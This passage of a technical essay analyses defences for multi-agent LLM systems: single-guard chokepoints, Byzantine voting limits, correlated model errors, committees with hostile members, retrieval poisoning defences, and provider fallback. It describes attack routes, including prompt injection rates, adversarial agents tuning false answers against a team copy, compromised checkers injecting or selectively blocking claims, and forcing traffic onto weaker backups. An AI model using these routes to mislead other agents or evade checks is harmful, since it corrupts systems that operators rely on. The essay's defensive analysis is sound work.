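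In a separate test, unprotected teams used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds per run, which suggests that screening multiplies token use by about three to eight. In the same test, a layer that checked claims but could not block them barely helped. Only 3% of runs avoided infection, compared with 2% with no defence.

In the spreading model, screening slows the growth of an error but doesn't stop it. For the LangGraph star, the fitted adoption chance *b* fell from 0.42 to 0.04 in the strict mode, but the correction rate *d* was zero, so *b*λ still exceeded *d*. A team that works much longer than the test teams might therefore lose some of the protection. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the screening.

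### When the guard becomes a hub

The main objection to these designs is that a compromised guard can endanger everything it protects. A scanner reads all the code, a gateway holds all the keys, and a message checker handles every message. The scanner that led to LiteLLM's March compromise was itself a security check.

Xie and colleagues' layer has the same weakness. Agents trust what it sends them, so an attacker who controlled it could add false claims to any message. Even without an attacker, if the layer confirms a false claim by mistake, that claim becomes part of the record it uses to check later claims, and true claims that contradict the record may then fail.

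A guard can still be worth having. Suppose each of the firm's 20 applications has an independent 5% yearly chance of compromise. A guard in front of them cuts this to 0.5%, but has a 2% chance of being compromised itself, which would expose all 20. The expected number of exposed applications falls from 1 to about 0.5 a year. However, the guard accounts for 0.4 of that, and the chance of losing all 20 in one year rises from almost nothing to 2%. If the guard's own risk were above about 4.5%, it would also raise the expected number of exposed applications.

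One defense is to give a security component only the permissions it needs. A code scanner has to read code, but it doesn't need the keys for publishing it. If LiteLLM had run the scanner in an environment without those keys, the malicious version of the scanner could still have reported that bad code was safe, but it couldn't have stolen the keys.

The guard should also fail independently of what it protects. A checker built on the same base model as the agents may accept the same false claims. Protections can also share a weakness through their controls, as LiteLLM's did in October through the owner's token. Operators also have to decide whether to let messages through unchecked when the guard goes down, which removes the protection, or to stop them, which makes the guard a chokepoint.

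A third option is to let the checker block messages but not write them. An attacker who controls such a checker can let bad messages through or stop good ones, but cannot invent a claim and send it to every agent. Xie and colleagues' layer could work this way if it either forwarded the sender's text unchanged or rejected it. Its feedback would also have to be limited to something like the rejected claim's ID number, since free text would give an attacker another way to write to agents.

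This restriction may make the system somewhat less useful, because one bad claim would block a whole message until the sender fixed the claim. AGrail replaced whole messages that it flagged as unsafe, and only 11% of its runs ended in a usable product.

An attacker could also mislead by blocking messages, letting a false claim through and stopping every message that contradicts it. Zhou and colleagues found that failures caused by missing information often produce no immediate warning. The firm would therefore need to keep a log of blocked messages that the checker cannot edit and have someone read it.

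## Redundancy, voting and model diversity

A firm can ask several guards or models the same question and act on the answer most of them give. This is safer than relying on one only if they rarely fail in the same way and no attacker controls the part of the system that counts their answers. In tests from 2026, groups of models usually beat their average member, but often did not beat their best one.

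### Agreement when some members lie

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how large a group must be to reach agreement when some members lie and can tell different colleagues different things. In their example, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With three generals, a single traitor can prevent this:

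1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because that is what a loyal commander ordered.
2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully reports his order to the first. The first lieutenant has received exactly the same messages as before, so he attacks.
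3. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant obeys the order he received and retreats. Two loyal lieutenants have done different things.

With a fourth general, each lieutenant can compare three reports and follow the majority. A group with *f* liars needs at least 3*f* + 1 members. If 3*f* were enough, three generals could each play the parts of a third of the group and solve the three-general case, which has no solution.

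Signatures change the result because a traitor cannot alter a signed order when passing it on, and a commander who signs two different orders reveals himself as a traitor. Loyal members can then agree no matter how many traitors there are, although the order they agree on may still be a bad one.

An AI team can avoid the problem with a trusted counter, a program that collects one answer from each member and announces the majority. Members can then no longer send different answers to different colleagues, so *f* + 1 honest members outvote *f* liars. The team needs only 2*f* + 1 members, which is three for one liar and five for two. But the counter is now the chokepoint, because an attacker who controls it can announce any result regardless of the votes. Signed answers can avoid this, since every member can check the same set of votes and count them itself.

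The limit of 3*f* + 1 describes the worst case. In tests, the LLM agents in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* often coped with more liars than the limit allows, but this doesn't guarantee that they always will. Those agents can work out the answer alone, whereas a lieutenant in the Byzantine generals problem cannot.

LLM agents can also fail to reach any agreement. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) placed lying agents in groups that had to settle on a number, and most of the failures occurred because the group reached no decision rather than because it chose a bad value. It therefore seems safer to have ordinary code run the vote and to use LLMs only to produce the answers.

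Lamport and colleagues add that voting works only if all the honest members start from the same input, and that an important input needs several sources. Three models that read the same false travel policy will all vote for the wrong hotel limit, even though all three are honest.

### Errors with a shared cause

Suppose three models each answer wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

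3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose half of each model's errors come from one shared cause, such as a misleading web page in all their training data. On 5% of questions, all three err together. On the other 95%, each errs separately with probability 0.05/0.95, or 5.26%, so that its total is still 10%. The majority is then wrong in

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) = 5.8%

of cases, about twice as often. Extra models hardly help. Going from three to five reduces the majority's error from 2.8% to 0.9% if errors are independent, but only from 5.8% to 5.1% with the shared cause, and no number of models can bring it below 5%.

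This calculation assumes that models that err on the same question give the same wrong answer. If they gave three different wrong answers, there would be no majority, and the system could ask a person. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) includes the same caveat about a more general formula, in which the chance of error, *P*, varies from question to question but is the same for all three models. The majority's error rate is then the average of 3*P*² − 2*P*³ across questions. If *P* is always either 0 or 1, voting is no more accurate than a single model.

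An attacker does more damage than a shared cause of this size. If one of three models always gives the attacker's answer and the other two err independently 10% of the time, the majority can be wrong up to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the time, almost twice the error rate of one honest model. The rule of 2*f* + 1 votes doesn't prevent this because it assumes that honest members are right. With five models, one of them hostile, the majority can be wrong up to about 5% of the time.

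### Programs that fail together

Engineers tested the assumption of independence long before LLMs existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the computer acts on the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar signals show a missile. They ran every program on the same million test cases.

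Of the programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, but at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, including programs from different universities. For instance, several students forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle.

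Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they did not conclude that it is useless. Some of its supporters still objected, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three.

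These averages don't show that voting removed the rare mistakes but left a common one. One program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average program would have failed about 173 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same inputs. The most widespread fault was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

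### Whether mixed teams beat the best model

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain they calculated for independent failures, and the figure fell to 24% when one model wrote all five solutions. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. Their baseline assumes that all tests of one kind are equally hard, so some of the shortfall may come from hard tests rather than similar models, but users lose that part of the gain either way.

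The best pair of models produced correct programs 97% of the time, while the better of the two produced them 98% of the time alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found a larger gap. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4%. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that a combining rule should therefore be able to pick a minority answer if its reasoning is sound. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) concludes that diversity helps only if the selector that picks the answer is good enough.

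Choosing models that make different errors brings a small benefit. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) formed teams of three from eleven small open models. Teams chosen for both accuracy and differing errors scored 75.5%, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen for accuracy alone and about 72% for random teams.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject claims, solutions and code. Asking one model three times was almost worthless, because it nearly always repeated its mistakes. Models from different families did better but still had an average correlation of about 0.6. This is the correlation between hidden scores that the method infers from the votes, so it isn't comparable with the correlations between errors given earlier. In their simplest model,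 the error that remains with an unlimited number of voters is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

where *p* is each model's accuracy, ρ the correlation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, the result is 4.9%, so even an endless supply of models would remove only about half of one model's errors.

Voting looks unattractive if a firm knows which model is best and can trust it. It is more useful when the firm can't tell in advance which model will do badly on its task, or when an attacker might control one of the models.

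### How many votes to require

A system can act when any one member approves, when a majority does, or only when all do. If it requires *k* approvals out of *n*, an attacker must compromise *k* members to force an action and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) studied an agent system that combines the outputs of several models. Prompt injection compromised GPT-5.2 in 37% of trials, Llama-4-Maverick in 35% and DeepSeek-R1 in 31%. The paper argues that if the system acts on any one model's output, the most vulnerable model determines the risk. That is a lower limit, because an attack that fails on the most vulnerable model may work on another. The table shows what the three rates imply under each rule, if the models fail independently or if they fail on the same attacks as far as their rates allow:

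| Approvals required | Members needed to force an action | Members needed to block one | Attack success, independent | Attack success, greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 | 72% | 37% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 27% | 35% |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 4% | 31% |

If approval from any one model is enough, adding models makes the system more vulnerable. Requiring every model to approve is a strong defence only if different attacks fool different models, and it lets one compromised model stop all work.

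The right number of approvals also depends on which mistake is more harmful. Li and Hai compared rules on questions they had not used for fitting. Setting the threshold according to the harm from each kind of mistake reduced the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale. Also accounting for shared errors reduced it to 50.8. A firm can therefore get most of the benefit by requiring more approvals for a payment than for a reply, without measuring how the models' errors are correlated.

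### Groups with a hostile input or member

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, used manipulated text to attack LLMs that judge other work, both singly and in committees. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. If all seven had been as vulnerable as Gemma and failed independently, a majority vote would have raised the success rate to about 92%. The committee probably helped because most members resisted an attack tuned to another model. An attacker who practises against the whole committee might do better, since some of Maloyan's attacks carried over from one open model to another 62.6% of the time.

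In a debate, members can change their minds after reading each other's answers, so a hostile member can mislead the others as well as vote. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, had three agents debate hard maths problems for five rounds. For problems that all the honest agents had first solved correctly, they counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer. This happened 14% of the time with three honest copies of Llama 3.1 70B and 31% when one copy was hostile. With the hostile copy still present, the rate fell to 6% when they replaced one of the two honest copies with a different model, gpt-oss-120b.

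The researchers conclude that diversity can defend a group that already contains an attacker. But one of the two honest agents they measured in the last case was the new model, which may be better at maths. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a stronger one.

The same newcomer lowers accuracy if it is hostile. In a group with two honest Llama agents, the honest agents' final accuracy was 71% with an honest newcomer and 22% with a hostile one, compared with 42% for three Llama agents. On these figures, adding the newcomer instead of a third Llama agent raises expected accuracy if its chance of being hostile is below 29/49, or 59%. By Nilayam and colleagues' measure, the share of changed answers that end up wrong, the limit is 98%, because nearly all changes among the three Llama agents were already for the worse. Final accuracy is the better guide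 for a firm that has to act on the answers.

### Answering separately and then combining

Voting can also protect a model from false passages in a document store. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, keeps the retrieved passages apart:

1. The system fetches a fixed number of passages, for example ten.
2. The LLM answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others.
3. A fixed rule counts the answers, or the keywords in them, and discards those with too little support.

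A planted passage can spoil only the answer based on it, and can't make the model ignore the other nine passages. The system can therefore guarantee a correct result as long as the number of planted passages doesn't exceed a certain limit, whatever they contain.

That number depends on how clearly the genuine passages agree. Suppose six of ten passages support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer and three support neither. Each planted passage can push out one that supports the right answer and add a vote for the wrong one. The right answer still wins 4 to 3 with two planted passages, but loses 4 to 3 with three. In a simple count, the guarantee covers *m* planted passages only if the right answer leads by more than 2*m* votes before any are planted.

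The original PoisonedRAG experiment, in which all five retrieved passages could be false, far exceeds what any such guarantee covers. The later attacks, with one false passage per question, could be covered, but only if the right answer has at least three more genuine passages supporting it than any other answer. Many public facts meet that condition, but the firm's hotel limit doesn't if it appears in only one policy document, because one false passage is then enough for a tie.

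Accuracy can also suffer without an attack. If one passage gives the hotel limit for senior staff and another defines who counts as senior, neither answers the question alone. A strict rule may also discard a correct answer that only one passage contains. Processing ten passages separately takes at least ten model calls instead of one.

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, use a similar idea to combine agents' answers. They built an attack in which hostile agents refine their false answers against a copy of the team until the copy accepts them. It succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing ways of combining answers. Their defence, SecMAS, turns each answer into a vector with an embedding model, scores each answer by how similar it is to a large enough subset of the others, and picks the one with the highest score. It resisted all the attacks they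 tried, including versions designed to beat it.

SecMAS assumes that most agents in each group are honest, and that honest answers resemble each other more than they resemble false ones. Its guarantee only limits how far the chosen answer can be from the correct one in meaning, so that answer can still be wrong. For example, an answer of 250 euros could have nearly the same embedding vector as one of 150. An attacker also doesn't need to compromise a majority of agents if they control either of the design's two chokepoints, the manager agent that combines the answers or the embedding model that compares them.

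### Influence caps and trust weights

A group can also limit the weight given to each member. In the earlier example of gradual influence, agents gave 20% weight to a hub that never changed its view and 20% to their own starting views, which left the hub with half the final influence. Capping the hub's weight at 5% reduces its influence to 20%. Doubling the weight on starting views instead reduces the hub's influence only to 33% and makes the agents slower to accept honest corrections.

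Abedini and colleagues likewise warn that more stubborn agents find it harder to reach agreement, and that adding honest agents takes more computing power. They propose adjusting the weights during the discussion, so that a member that seems to be manipulating the others has less influence. They report that this defence also works against attackers who know about it, if the operator sets the model's parameters well.

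Adaptive weights work only if the system can tell a dishonest agent from an honest one that disagrees. If only one agent has read this week's travel policy, it will disagree with all the others, and lowering its weight for that makes the system more likely to keep the old limit. An attacker can also behave well until its weight is high. A fixed cap on each agent's weight avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on identifying attackers, but it limits honest experts as much as attackers.

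A cap on each agent's share of the vote is of little use if one party can supply many agents. With a 20% cap, an attacker needs three agents for a majority, and three copies of one corrupted model would be enough. The cap should therefore apply to the combined share of all agents with the same operator or base model.

### Switching between providers

A gateway can also send requests to a second provider when the first fails. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for less than an hour a year. But if a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud service they both use, both are down together for about 18 hours. The backup still removes about four fifths of the downtime, but a firm that multiplied the two rates would expect it to remove 99%.

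The calculation also assumes that the second provider has enough spare capacity for everyone who switches to it at once. There is little public evidence on whether large providers have that much. The accounts of the Amazon and Cloudflare outages don't settle the question. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists backup designs and fallback strategies for AI agents among the open research problems.

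A firm can send a few per cent of its normal requests to the backup at all times. This shows that the API key works and that the second model's answers are good enough, but not that the backup provider could handle the load if every other customer switched to it at once. To prepare for that surge, the firm would need to reserve capacity by contract or run a model on its own machines.

A backup model that differs in kind from the one it replaces can help when a similar one would not. For example, Hugging Face had to replace commercial models with an open-weight one to analyse the attack on its systems.

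Fallbacks can also help an attacker. If the backup model is easier to manipulate, an attacker may gain by overloading the main one so that requests go to the backup. The gateway must also hold a second provider's key, which gives an intruder more to steal.

### What diversity protects and what it exposes

Sending every request to several providers and following the majority makes it harder for an attacker to control the answers but easier to read the requests. Suppose a firm uses five providers, each with an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year. An attacker must compromise at least three to control the answers, and the chance of that is about 1 in 13,000. But each provider sees the whole request, so an attacker needs to compromise only one to read it. The chance of that rises from 2% with one provider to 9.6% with five.

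The benefit also disappears if the five share a part that the firm has overlooked. If all the requests go through one gateway, an attacker who controls it can read every question and rewrite every answer, whichever models are behind it. Five brand names are therefore weak evidence of diversity. The firm needs to know which gateways, cloud services, base models and document stores the five share.

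Some of the most useful variety may come from checks that aren't language models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. This is a design argument, not a test result, but it fits the evidence on shared errors. A spending limit in ordinary code or a phone call to a supplier is unlikely to fail because of a misconception that five LLMs learned from the same web pages.

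Xing and Lin point out that redundancy uses more computing power and energy, and suggest adjusting the amount of redundancy to the risk. A travel assistant could answer questions about hotel limits with one model, and consult others only before it books a room or makes a payment.
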